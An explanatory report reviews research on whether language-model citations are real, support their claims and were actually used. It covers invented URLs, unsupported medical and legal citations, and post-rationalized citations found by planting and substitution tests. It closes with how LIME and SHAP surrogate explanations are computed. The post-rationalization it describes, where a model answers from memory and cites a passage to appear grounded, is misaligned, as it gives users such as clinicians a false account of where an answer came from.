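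Rao and colleagues call their rates of invention lower bounds, but the rates are best read as estimates that could be too high or too low. Because the archive is incomplete, their method counts a real page as an invention if it disappeared before anyone archived it, as their footnote acknowledges. Other choices, such as leaving out pages that block automated visitors, push the rates down.

Medicine had some of the worst results in a second test, which covered 32 fields. In answers to healthcare questions, 17.4% of the web addresses cited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 were dead, compared with 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures include pages that once existed but had gone offline.

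The evaluation that found DeepSeek-R1's invented article also tested GPT-5.3, a model released in 2026, on nuclear medicine questions, and it counted tasks instead of links. GPT-5.3 gave invalid references in 2 of 27 tasks and fully valid ones in 9. In another 11 tasks, at least one reference was outdated or too generic, such as the name of a whole staging manual. PsyPost reports that no chatbot produced a fully accurate reference list in an audit with 250 medical prompts, though a single bad entry was enough for a list to fail.

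A checking tool can remove most dead links. Rao and colleagues gave three models a program that tests web addresses and let them revise their own citations for 435 questions. The share of dead addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, and the other two models had similar final rates. The paper also reports that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final addresses were hallucinated, which doesn't fit the 0.6% figure because the paper defines hallucinated addresses as a subset of dead ones. A smaller model called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged. The tool checks only that a page loads, so a model could replace a dead link with a working one unrelated to the claim.

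The developers are right that retrieval can greatly reduce invented sources, and a closed collection of documents can nearly eliminate them. But the open-web results don't support a claim that retrieval ends the problem. Most of the recorded failures now involve sources that exist but don't support the claim, and we can't infer much about how often this happens from a lower rate of invented sources.

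### Support in medical and legal answers

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, an automated test of medical citations. SourceCheckup splits a model's answer into separate statements, downloads the cited sources, and uses GPT-4o to judge whether any source supports each statement. The researchers ran it on 800 questions and seven models, which gave about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Doctors checked a sample of GPT-4o's judgments.

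Between 50% and 90% of answers, depending on the model, contained at least one statement that the cited sources did not support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of answers contained at least one such statement. Stanford HAI reported the same 30% for GPT-4 with retrieval in its account of an earlier version of the study.

Taken together, the last two figures suggest that unsupported statements are concentrated in certain answers. If 30% of all statements lack support, and all of them fall in roughly half of the answers, then about 60% of the statements in those answers lack support, assuming that answers are of similar length. The clinician's risk would vary widely between answers, with about half fully supported and many of the others mostly unsupported. Spot-checking one citation per answer could therefore be more useful than the 30%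 alone suggests.

Legal research offers a closer comparison of systems with and without retrieval. In 2024 tests for *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put just over 200 questions to commercial research tools and to GPT-4 without retrieval. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support its claim. The hallucination rate was 43% for GPT-4, about 33% for Westlaw's tool, and about 17% each for Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI.

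LexisNexis advertised its linked legal citations as free of hallucination, which could be true in the narrow sense that the links led to real documents. But in one answer, Lexis+ AI presented the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current, although the Supreme Court had overruled the case behind it in 2022. That citation would pass an entailment check, because the overruled case does set out the test.

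Ask Practical Law AI's low hallucination rate also depends on counting incomplete answers in the total. It gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, and more than two in five of its complete answers were hallucinated.

All these products have changed since 2024. The legal research edition of the *Vals Legal AI Report* (October 2025) gave three specialist products and ChatGPT similar accuracy scores of around 80%, with the specialists ahead on the quality of their legal authorities. These results don't show that the earlier problem has shrunk, because neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters, which owns the other two tools, took part, and the scores don't measure how often citations fail to support their claims.

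### Support across search-augmented models in 2026

In the largest recent measurement, Seo and colleagues asked ten models with web search 11,200 questions from expert forums, on subjects from medicine and law to programming. They ran the test in March and April 2026, and the models included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers then downloaded the cited pages and could evaluate 761,495 of about 1.27 million citations.

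Seo and colleagues had a judge grade each citation from 5 to 1. A 5 means the page supports every claim in the cited text. A 4 means the answer dropped an important qualifier, and a 3 means the answer stated a cautious finding as certain or reversed the finding. A 2 means the page is only loosely relevant. A 1 means the page supports none of the claims. They call this lowest grade "fabricated", although the pages are real.

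By their count, 30.6% of citations failed, meaning they received a grade of 1 or 2. The failure rate ranged from 12.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 44.9% for the worst model. If an answer cited a guideline warning that fluconazole strengthens warfarin but claimed the opposite, the citation could get a 3 and pass. A clinician would surely consider that error worse than citing a loosely relevant page.

Comparisons between companies need some care because the researchers extracted the cited text in different ways. Anthropic and Google return citations as structured blocks, so the researchers could take the cited text directly. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, they took two sentences around each citation marker, which can include claims the source wasn't cited for. They consider this conservative because it won't miss the cited claim. But the extra text could also make good citations from these three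 companies look worse.

*What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (Zhen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) quotes a 2023 audit of four search engines by Liu, Zhang and Liang, in which 74.5% of citations supported their sentence and 51.5% of sentences had full support. The failure rate per citation was therefore 25.5%, compared with 30.6% in 2026. This difference does not show that citations have deteriorated, because the two studies used different questions, systems and grading methods.

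Zhen and colleagues, who work for firms in Beijing, also checked the contact details in answers from four Chinese platforms and could not find about 71% of them in the text of the crawled pages. Some may have come from parts of a page that the software failed to capture, but a wrong phone number for a clinic is a practical problem whatever its origin.

The share of answers that contain a failure can also be much higher than the failure rate per citation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had unsupported claims in 13.1% of its citations but in 62.9% of its responses, because it averaged 12.7 citations per response. If failures were independent, about 83% of responses with that many citations would contain at least one failure. The lower observed figure suggests that failures cluster in certain responses, as they do in SourceCheckup, though variation in the number of citations per response would also lower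 it.

Seo and colleagues found that 71.3% to 96.1% of responses, depending on the model, contained at least one misleading citation. They report this as up to 96% of users encountering a misleading citation, but they measured responses, not users. A response counts if any citation lacks support, comes from an unsuitable type of source, or has a purpose that conflicts with the question, such as an advertisement cited for a factual query. A response with nine citations therefore counts even if the only problem is one weak blog.

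### When the supporting source is a poor one

To judge suitability, Seo and colleagues drew up a table that scores six types of publisher in ten subject areas, and panels of specialists checked it. Blogs and forums get the lowest score for medicine, but forums get the highest for programming, where sites such as Stack Overflow are authoritative. Across all subjects, 27.1% of citations were to unsuitable types of source, compared with 38.3% in medicine, law and finance.

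Models that cited suitable sources did not necessarily cite sources that supported their claims. Only 8.0% of GPT-5's citations were to unsuitable sources, but 42.3% did not support the text. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 30.1% and 12.3%. On one question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, while those from Google and Perplexity cited marketing blogs, and 80–100% of these citations did not support the text. A clinician reading the ten answers would not see this difference unless she opened the links.

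Models from the same company tended to cite similar sources. Differences between companies accounted for 96% of the variation in suitability between the ten models, which suggests that the search system matters more than the language model. That percentage is rough because there were only five companies. The table of publishers is also crude because it ignores date and differences in quality within a type, so it gives an outdated guideline on a government website the highest score and a careful hospital pharmacist's blog the lowest.

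Other studies define a good source differently. *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine* (2025) examined 3,081 links in Microsoft Copilot's answers about dietary supplements and classed 72.7% as unverified. Unregulated medical websites alone made up 61.4%. The study counted Wikipedia, news sites and supplement manufacturers as verified, so a stricter reviewer would have rejected more. By contrast, in the knee injury study, 23 of the 25 journal articles that Gemini cited supported its statements appropriately. None of the 25 appeared in the two professional guidelines that the evaluators used as their standard, so mostly accurate citations can still miss the evidence that specialists relied on.

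A cited page may itself be AI-generated. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, including some about drug interactions, like the clinician's. They then ran the text of 19,154 different cited pages through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated writing. It classified 3,056 of the pages (16%) as AI-generated.

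AI-generated pages made up 27.8% of Copilot's citations, 14.7% of Gemini's, 9.4% of Perplexity's and 7.3% of ChatGPT's. Allaham and Diakopoulos calculated these shares from all cited pages, including those whose text they could not extract, so the shares are not directly comparable with the overall 16%. About 97% of the AI-generated pages came from outside the 25 most frequently cited websites, so a clinician is more likely to find one on an unfamiliar site than on Wikipedia or a government site.

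The detector's errors probably make the overall figure too low. When Allaham and Diakopoulos tested Pangram on 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-generated, it missed 31.4% of them. They could not confirm that all the articles were AI-generated, so the true miss rate may be lower. In a sample of 200 human-written texts, Pangram did not flag any as AI-generated, though web pages vary more than any such sample.

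An AI-generated page could describe the interaction between fluconazole and warfarin accurately, and a citation to it would pass every test of support. But if another language model wrote the page from its parametric memory and nobody checked it, the clinician has a second unverified answer instead of the evidence she expected.

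## Whether the model used the source it cites

Users tend to assume that a cited document influenced the answer, an assumption van Dort and Heuss call critical and unverified. Researchers have tested it mainly by changing what the model reads and running it again. Some copy words from the answer into an unrelated passage and check whether the model then cites that passage. Others change a fact in the passages and check whether the answer changes to match.

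### What makes a citation faithful

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the paper that introduced citation faithfulness, sets three conditions for it. The first two come from the earlier definition: the document must support the claim and have a causal effect on it. The third is that the system must have retrieved the document and given it to the model.

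The claim is the full assertion, even when the citation marker covers a single word. In the penguin answer discussed earlier, "tallest" stands for the claim that emperor penguins are the tallest penguins in the world, so a document that merely contains the word "tallest" would not support it.

A log of the model's input shows which documents it received, and a reader can open a cited document to check whether it supports the claim. But the reader cannot tell from the output whether the document affected what the model wrote. The clinician sees the same sentence and the same "[2]" whether the model took the interaction from the guideline or recalled it and then found that the guideline agrees. The two cases differ only in what the model would have written if the guideline had been different.

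Wallat and colleagues derive two tests from their definition. If someone alters the relevant part of a cited document, the model should change its claim or base it on something else, such as a different passage or its memory. If someone adds an irrelevant document, the citations should stay the same as long as the answer does. They ran only the second test, because a change in the basis for a claim would not show in the output and current methods cannot trace it well enough.

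### Planting the answer's words in another passage

The test has four steps:

1. Command R+ answered 1,444 real search questions, with five Wikipedia passages for each, and cited its sources.
2. The researchers took a short phrase that the model had cited and added it to the end of a passage that was not a source for it.
3. They asked the question again with the altered passage in the input.
4. They checked whether the phrase reappeared in the new answer and whether the model now cited the altered passage for it.

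For example, the model correctly named Carl Weathers as the actor who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky* and cited two passages. The researchers then added the words "Carl Weathers" to a passage about President Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model gave the same answer but now also cited the Nixon passage.

| Passage that received the phrase | Tests | Phrase reappeared | Altered passage cited | Share of reappearances |
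| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random passage from another question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Relevant passage the model had not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| Passage the model had cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

Wallat and colleagues left out the cases where the phrase did not reappear, since a new answer has no old citation to compare with.

The researchers planted the answer's words in a relevant passage. In cases where those words reappeared, the model cited that passage up to 57% of the time. Their abstract states that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. Their conclusion is closer to what they measured, stating that up to 57% of such insertions result in post-rationalization.

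That figure does not measure how often ordinary citations are unfaithful, because the researchers designed the altered passages to attract a wrong citation. The test also does not show where the model got the name "Carl Weathers". The model may have read the name in one of the two original passages and then cited every passage that contained it. In that case, the two original citations could be faithful even though the Nixon citation is not. To estimate a rate for ordinary citations, the researchers would have to test the original citations.

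A planted phrase may also look like real evidence when the passage is on the right subject. If a passage about the *Rocky* films ends with "Carl Weathers", a reader might take that as the answer. To check for this, Wallat and colleagues took each case where the model had cited an altered passage and gave the model only that passage. The model produced the original phrase 14–21% of the time, so most of the altered passages probably did not convey the claim.

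In the comparison test, the model received only the passages it had originally cited, and it produced the phrase in at most about four cases in ten. A model that had drawn its answer from those passages should have done so far more often. Wallat and colleagues suggest that the model's answers are unstable, or that some of the original citations were themselves unfaithful, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

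### Repeating the test with a control

In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan repeated the planting test with a control that the original lacked. The example of the Joker and the Batman television episode comes from their study. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and required exactly one citation per sentence. They planted the four consecutive words from the answer that had the most letters.

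A raw count of citations to the altered passage includes any that the model would have made anyway. Khan and Bhuyan therefore ran the same input without the planted words and subtracted:

effect of planting = share citing the passage with the planted words − share citing it without them

For relevant passages that the model had not cited, the control rate is necessarily zero. Taking out the four words restores the original input, and the model, set to choose the most probable token every time, repeats its original answer. For random passages, the measured control rate was 17 in 7,625, or 0.2%.

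| Dataset | Source of passages | Effect in relevant uncited passages | Effect in random passages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NQ | Wikipedia | 14.0% (52 of 371) | 10.8 points |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 9.1% (29 of 319) | 4.4 points |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 14.8% (64 of 433) | 7.6 points |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 2.9% (25 of 864) | 2.1 points |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven. The three datasets together give about one in eight. This is again the share of citations that planted words could capture, not the share that were unfaithful to begin with. The rate on web pages was low, so a figure from one dataset does not describe a model in general.

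The control exposed an artefact in the variant that plants words in a passage the answer already cites for another sentence. If the researchers counted a citation to that passage anywhere in the answer, the rate was 100% without planting, because they had selected passages that the answer already cited. The rate with planting was 79–90%, which made planting appear to work even though it had lowered the rate by 10 to 21 points.

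When they counted only citations on the sentence whose words they had planted, planting raised the citation rate by 10.6 to 19.7 points, though only RAGTruth had enough questions for a firm estimate. Wallat and colleagues say they counted citations only for the original statement, so this artefact probably does not explain their 55%.

Differences between the studies help explain why the new rates are so much lower than 57%. Command R+ cited about three documents per statement on average, so it could add the altered passage and keep the others, whereas Khan and Bhuyan's model had to abandon its original source. The two models also differ greatly in size and training.

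Khan and Bhuyan also kept every record, whether or not the planted words reappeared. They point out that the words reappeared in 60–74% of answers even when nothing was planted, so their reappearance shows only that the model repeated itself. Filtering on reappearance explains only part of the gap, because counting all 702 original tests still gives a rate of at least 39%, nearly three times the 14.0% on questions from the same dataset. Running Command R+ with one citation per sentence would show how much of the remaining difference comes from that rule.

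A captured citation could be a clumsy attempt to follow the prompt rather than post-rationalization. The prompt told the model to answer using only the numbered passages, and after planting, the altered passage does contain the answer's words. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this ambiguity and have not checked a sample by hand to see which explanation fits. Under either explanation, the citation followed the passage's wording more than its meaning.

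The study also tested whether training a model to answer correctly improves its citations. It compared a Qwen model with three search agents (Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search) that other developers had trained from it using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a reward. The rewards were mainly for final answers that matched a reference. On NQ, the agents' citations followed the planted words 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7% of the time, compared with 14.0% for the original model. R-Search did worse than the original on web pages, at 5.9% compared with 2.9%. The lack of improvement is not surprising, since the rewards did not depend on the citations.

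The study could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more. Seven points is half the original rate on NQ and more than the original rate on RAGTruth, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. Khan and Bhuyan also gave the agents fixed passages, although the agents had been trained to run their own searches and might cite differently when they choose what to read.

### Changing a fact in the passages

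In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether a model's answer depends on the retrieved passages. They chose a number, typically a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. They classed the claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the false number, and from memory if it repeated the original. They discarded most cases where it gave both numbers or neither.

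When the altered passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B repeated that date. But when they dated the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, it gave the correct year, 1977, and still cited three of the passages.

The table shows the results on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions.

| Model | Claims from memory |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% (6 of 498) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% (27 of 417) |
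| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% (38 of 456) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% (35 of 426) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% (56 of 420) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% (70 of 446) |

The rate tends to rise with size among the Qwen models, but the type of model matters at least as much, since Llama-3.1-8B had nearly twice the rate of a Qwen model of similar size. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages, so a citation gave the reader almost no information about where a claim came from.

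The rates also depend on how far the researchers moved the date. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of claims from memory was 4.6% when the false date was 2–5 years from the true one, 8.2% at 18–40 years, and 16.3% at 120–200 years. For the 14B model, the figures were 8.5%, 13.3% and 17.6%. Rejecting an absurd date is sensible, so the small changes probably give the fairest estimate. Abbas and colleagues accept that their measure partly reflects resistance to implausible evidence.

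An early version of the test roughly doubled some of the rates because the researchers had changed dates in the passages but not in their titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could give the year as 2029 in its text, so a model that answered "2016" might have read it in the title. When people labeled 97 cases without seeing the original labels, they disagreed with 18 of them, 15 because of this error. Correcting it cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2% and for Llama from 22.3% to 15.7%. Some clues may remain, since a passage can reveal a year indirectly through someone's age or an anniversary.

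In about a quarter of Qwen2.5-14B's records, the answer included the false number, the true one and a note that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages. Leaving them out would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

These rates are also not a reliable measure of the share of claims that originally came from memory. Without any passages, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right number for 220 of its claims, but for 191 of those it switched to the false number when the passages were altered. Removing the passages would probably have left those 191 answers unchanged. Whether the passages caused the original answers therefore depends on whether the comparison is with altered passages or with no passages, and the definition of faithfulness above does not specify which to use.

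Some researchers test the model by removing evidence instead. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) tests a system for sorting money-laundering alerts by removing a critical piece of evidence and scoring how consistently the model updates its reasons and citations. Ordinary RAG scored 0.57, and a version that also tested its explanations against altered cases scored 0.76. A system could do well on this test and badly on substitution, or the reverse, so anyone who claims its citations are faithful should specify the test.

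Abbas and colleagues also used entailment checks to try to detect claims a model made from memory rather than from the source, but the results were no better than chance. Their main NLI model had an AUROC between 0.452 and 0.553 across the six language models. Three other NLI models did little better. Checking claims against only the cited passage gave an AUROC of 0.532 for Qwen2.5-7B.

They attribute this to post-rationalization, in which a model answers from memory and then chooses a passage that agrees with its answer, so the passage supports the claim. This explanation is sound for ordinary use, where memory and passage usually agree.

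In the experiment, the altered passages contradicted the claims made from memory, so agreement between passage and memory does not explain the result. Qwen2.5-7B made 35 claims from memory, and none cited a passage containing the number it stated. The NLI model still gave these claims a higher average entailment score (0.329) than claims from the passages (0.214). A reader could have seen the conflict by comparing the numbers, such as "1977" and "1952". The experiment therefore shows that these NLI models miss plain numerical contradictions, which better software might fix. But no improvement in entailment checking can reveal the source of a claim when the passage and the model's memory agree.

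### Larger and more recent models

These citation experiments used open models with up to 14 billion parameters and one older model with 104 billion. The trend among the Qwen models might suggest that the largest current models rely on memory even more, but the evidence on the largest models is indirect and mixed.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested how often models follow a false statement, without asking them for citations. Each of 450 factual questions came with one sentence that contradicted the correct answer, such as a wrong name for a film's director. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. These models can therefore let a text override their memory. But a single confident sentence is a much simpler input than five overlapping passages, and the test does not show where an answer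 comes from when text and memory agree.

The rates fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5 when the models first answered from memory and then saw the contradicting sentence. This could matter for systems that draft an answer before looking for sources. In this setup, all five models in the study also kept their original answers more often for well-known facts than for obscure ones. If medical facts follow the same pattern, a model would be more likely to keep its original answer about a textbook interaction, such as the one between fluconazole and warfarin.

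*DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) reports contrary evidence. It compared GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 with a system designed to correct its own retrieval and citations on scientific questions. GPT-5.5 led on most of the official scores but scored only 0.417 on the paper's measure of citation faithfulness, compared with 0.758 for the corrective system. The paper infers that the large models answered mostly from their training when the retrieved documents were noisy. That is plausible, but the measure tests whether the cited text supports the answer, not whether it influenced it, so a model that used its documents but misread them would also score badly.

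The planting and substitution tests require only that a researcher can supply the passages and rerun the model. Researchers could therefore run them on most large commercial models through the interfaces that developers already use, even though those models' internal calculations are hidden.

### Whether faithfulness matters if the source is right

People often write from memory and look up a reference afterwards. A doctor drafting a letter might recall that fluconazole interacts with warfarin and then find a guideline to cite. A colleague who finds the interaction in that guideline has good reason to accept it, even though the doctor found the guideline afterwards. By the same argument, a clinician who confirms a claim in a correct source doesn't need to know whether the model used that source.

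This is largely right when the reader opens the source and the literature agrees on the question. Khan and Bhuyan object that post-rationalization defeats the check a careful reader would make, because the passage contains the claim's wording. But in their Batman example, the passage is a plot summary with a few stray words at the end. A reader would see that it leaves out who played the Joker in the film, so an ordinary check of whether the passage supports the claim would catch the error.

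The clinician may trust the answer without opening the source because a respected guideline is cited beside it. Faithfulness alone would not protect her if the guideline were out of date. If the citation is correct, the guideline supports the claim, even if the model found it afterwards. But she doesn't know whether it is correct, and the planting tests show that a model that picks sources by matching words will sometimes pick one that doesn't support the claim. For readers who don't check, then, the main danger of post-rationalization is that it can produce incorrect citations, which a developer can measure directly.

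A source chosen because it agrees with a claim is also weaker evidence than one chosen only for its relevance. Suppose a clinician thinks a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and a system searches a large literature for a paper that agrees with it. If the system would find one 95% of the time when the claim is true and 60% of the time when it is false, finding one raises the probability to only about 61%. Now suppose the system picks the most relevant paper regardless of its conclusion, and that paper would agree 90% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Agreement then raises the probability to about 82%. These figures are invented, but they show why the selection method matters even when the reader checks the paper carefully.

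There is some evidence that models favour sources that agree with the claim they are cited for. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to supply citations for 599 places in scientific texts, chosen so that a third of the original human citations contrasted with the surrounding claim. Only about 10% of the model's citations did, with or without live web search. Because of how the sample was chosen, the human figure does not show how often scientists cite opposing work. The study covers scientific writing, so the preference may be weaker when a clinician asks a question.

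This objection is strongest where the literature is divided and the system searches for sources after answering. It is weak for the warfarin interaction, which is well established, and for a guideline that has already weighed the conflicting studies. Faithful citation would not fully solve the problem, because a model could draw its answer from one passage, cite it, and ignore another that disagrees. A clinician facing a disputed question would benefit more from a system that showed her the opposing passage.

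The strongest argument for faithfulness is that sources change. Suppose a hospital revises its guideline to require a blood test within three days instead of a week, and replaces the old version in the tool's collection. A tool that takes its advice from the guideline should now recommend three days, but one that answers from memory may keep recommending a week and cite the new guideline for it. A clinician who reads the guideline would notice the error, but the hospital could not rely on tests of citation correctness from before the revision, because the tool's memory matched the guideline then.

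The substitution experiment roughly simulates such a revision. With small date changes, the two models that Abbas and colleagues tested kept the old value in 4.6% and 8.5% of cases. Those rates are low for a casual question, but a hospital would find them worrying for treatment advice.

In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline for each of 1,709 real changes. Another language model judged whether each response recognised the change, was clinically correct, and included everything important in the new recommendation. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the 14, recognised 98.0% of the changes and was clinically correct 91.6% of the time, but fully included the new guidance only 77.9% of the time.

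Memory is only part of the explanation, because the input also contained the old recommendation. Many of the errors did not involve old advice at all. In a closer analysis of Qwen3-4B, a small model, 41.5% of responses failed to include the new guidance fully, but only 5.9% retained outdated content. Responses also commonly left out an important condition or misstated how strong the recommendation was. Prompting the model to prioritise the revised evidence reduced outdated content to 4.3% but did not significantly improve how often responses included the new guidance in full. A hospital that updates its documents therefore needs to test the tool's answers again, even if the tool reliably uses its sources.

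Wallat and colleagues propose that a model should leave claims from memory uncited or cite "model memory" as their source. This would be more honest than requiring the model to cite a passage in every sentence, and the clinician would know which claims to look up herself. But a developer first needs a way to identify those claims in ordinary answers, and none of the detection methods that Abbas and colleagues compared was accurate enough to act on.

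Khan and Bhuyan suggest penalizing models during training whenever their citations follow planted words. This targets the fault directly, but the test always puts those words at the end of a passage. A model could avoid the penalty by learning to ignore the ends of passages, so a developer would need to confirm the improvement with a different test, such as changing the facts in the passages.

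## How a surrogate explanation is computed

The surrogate that produced the refused applicant's list of factors is built by running the same kind of experiment used to test citation faithfulness, but many more times.

A loan model much smaller than the bank's makes the arithmetic easy to check. Suppose it considers only whether an applicant's income is low and whether his debt is high, and gives these probabilities of refusal:

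| | Modest debt | High debt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adequate income | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Low income | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The applicant has a low income and high debt, so his probability of being refused is 0.9. Correcting either problem would lower it to 0.1.

### One simple model for everyone, or one per case

A surrogate is trained on the complex model's outputs, not on what later happened to people. A surrogate of the bank's model therefore predicts which applicants the model will reject, whether or not they would have repaid.

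A global surrogate is a single simple model that approximates the original model on all inputs. The analyst might run 10,000 past applications through the bank's model and train a shallow decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, to predict the scores. A tree with two questions, about income and debt, reproduces the small loan model perfectly. A real credit model with thirty features could need hundreds of branches, and a tree short enough to read will predict the wrong score for some applicants.

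A local surrogate imitates the model only around one case. Even one that fits an applicant well may be useless for the next, so the analyst fits a new one for each. Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME this way because a readable model that is faithful to the original everywhere is hard to find. They point out that a feature can matter a great deal across all cases and very little in a particular one, or the reverse.

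### LIME step by step

LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any model that an analyst can query:

1. Describe the case as a set of components that a person can understand, such as the words in a text or the patches of an image.
2. Make altered copies of the case by removing random components.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
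5. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, using only a few components.
6. Report that model's coefficients as the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 altered copies of an input to explain a prediction by a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. With 1,000 trees, this took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining each prediction by a large image network took about ten minutes.

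They state the aim as a minimisation problem:

explanation of x = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

- **x** is the case to explain, and **f** is the complex model.
- **g** is a candidate surrogate, and **G** is the family of surrogates the analyst allows, here linear models.
- **πₓ** is the weighting rule, which gives each altered copy z a weight πₓ(z) according to its distance from x.
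- **L** is the surrogate's total error. For each copy, LIME squares the difference between f's output and g's, multiplies it by the copy's weight, and adds up the results.
- **Ω(g)** is a penalty for complexity. In LIME it is zero if g uses no more than K components and infinite if it uses more, so K is a strict limit on the length of the list.

LIME picks the K components with lasso, a type of regression that shrinks weak coefficients to zero, because trying every possible set would take too long. It then refits the linear model with only those components, so a component can affect the score and still be missing from the explanation.

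### A linear fit to the loan model

The small loan model has only four possible inputs, so an analyst can query them all. If she gives them equal weight, the best linear fit is

refusal = −0.1 + 0.4 × (low income) + 0.4 × (high debt)

where each bracket is 1 if the applicant has the problem and 0 if he doesn't.

| Applicant | Model | Linear surrogate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither problem | 0.1 | −0.1 |
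| Low income only | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| High debt only | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Both problems | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The usual measure of fidelity here is R², which is 1 for a perfect imitation and 0 for a surrogate no better than always predicting the average. The squared errors in the table add up to 0.16, and the squared differences between the model's outputs and their average, 0.3, add up to 0.48. R² is therefore 1 − 0.16/0.48, or about 0.67.

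Correcting income alone lowers the probability of refusal by 0.4 in the surrogate but by 0.8 in the model. The surrogate has one fixed weight for income, so it cannot represent a rule in which income matters only when debt is high.

The surrogate can also err in the opposite direction. Suppose another bank's model gives a probability of 0.9 to anyone with either problem and 0.1 to people with neither. The equal-weight fit again has coefficients of 0.4 and 0.4 and an R² of 0.67, but an applicant with both problems stays at 0.9 if he corrects only his income. Two applicants could therefore receive identical lists even though one needs to fix a single problem and the other needs to fix both.

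### What the analyst has to choose

LIME gives a copy at distance D a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where σ is the width of the neighbourhood and determines how quickly the weights fall with distance. A copy at distance 2 hardly counts when σ is 1, with a weight of about 0.02, but has a weight of 0.64 when σ is 3. LIME's default width is three-quarters of the square root of the number of features, which is 3 for a model with sixteen features. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, argue that this default is too large for the explanation to be truly local.

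Narrowing the neighbourhood raises the coefficients in the loan explanation. They rise from 0.4 to 0.53 if each altered feature halves a copy's weight, and they approach 0.8, the correct value for a single correction, as the neighbourhood shrinks further. But the surrogate then predicts a refusal probability of about −0.7 for an applicant who corrects both problems. A linear surrogate cannot be right about all four applicants at any neighbourhood width.

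The analyst also chooses how to sample. LIME draws copies of the input widely and then gives distant ones less weight, so much of its sample may contribute little. LEMON also uses a linear surrogate but draws its copies only from the neighbourhood. When Shrestha and colleagues tested both, LEMON's errors were 47% lower than LIME's on average. The comparison somewhat favours LEMON because the test samples came from the same kind of neighbourhood sampling, but it shows that a poor fit isn't always due to the surrogate being linear.

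Another setting, K, is the number of features to report. With K set to 1, an explanation of the small loan model would list either income or debt, and the choice between them would be arbitrary. A short list is easier to read, but the applicant cannot tell whether the bank left out a feature because it had no effect or because the list was full.

Finally, the analyst has to decide what it means to remove a feature. For text, LIME deletes the word, and for images, it greys out the patch. Some behaviour can't be explained by removing parts of the input. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", which no list of patches can explain because the tone covers the whole picture. In a loan application, income and debt can't be deleted because every applicant has some level of each, so the analyst has to substitute another value.

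Researchers have proposed changes to nearly all of these settings. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) is a survey of LIME's variants, and Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, list fourteen variants, including their own. A bank that reports only that it "used LIME" omits most of what another analyst would need to reproduce the explanation.

### Dividing the score with Shapley values

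SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses game theory to define a feature's contribution. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its output for a baseline.

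For the small loan model, the baseline is an applicant with adequate income and modest debt, whose refusal probability is 0.1. The calculation replaces these features with the refused man's low income and high debt, one at a time, in both possible orders. In either order, the first change adds nothing to the probability and the second adds 0.8. Each feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders, which is 0.4.

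With M features, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]
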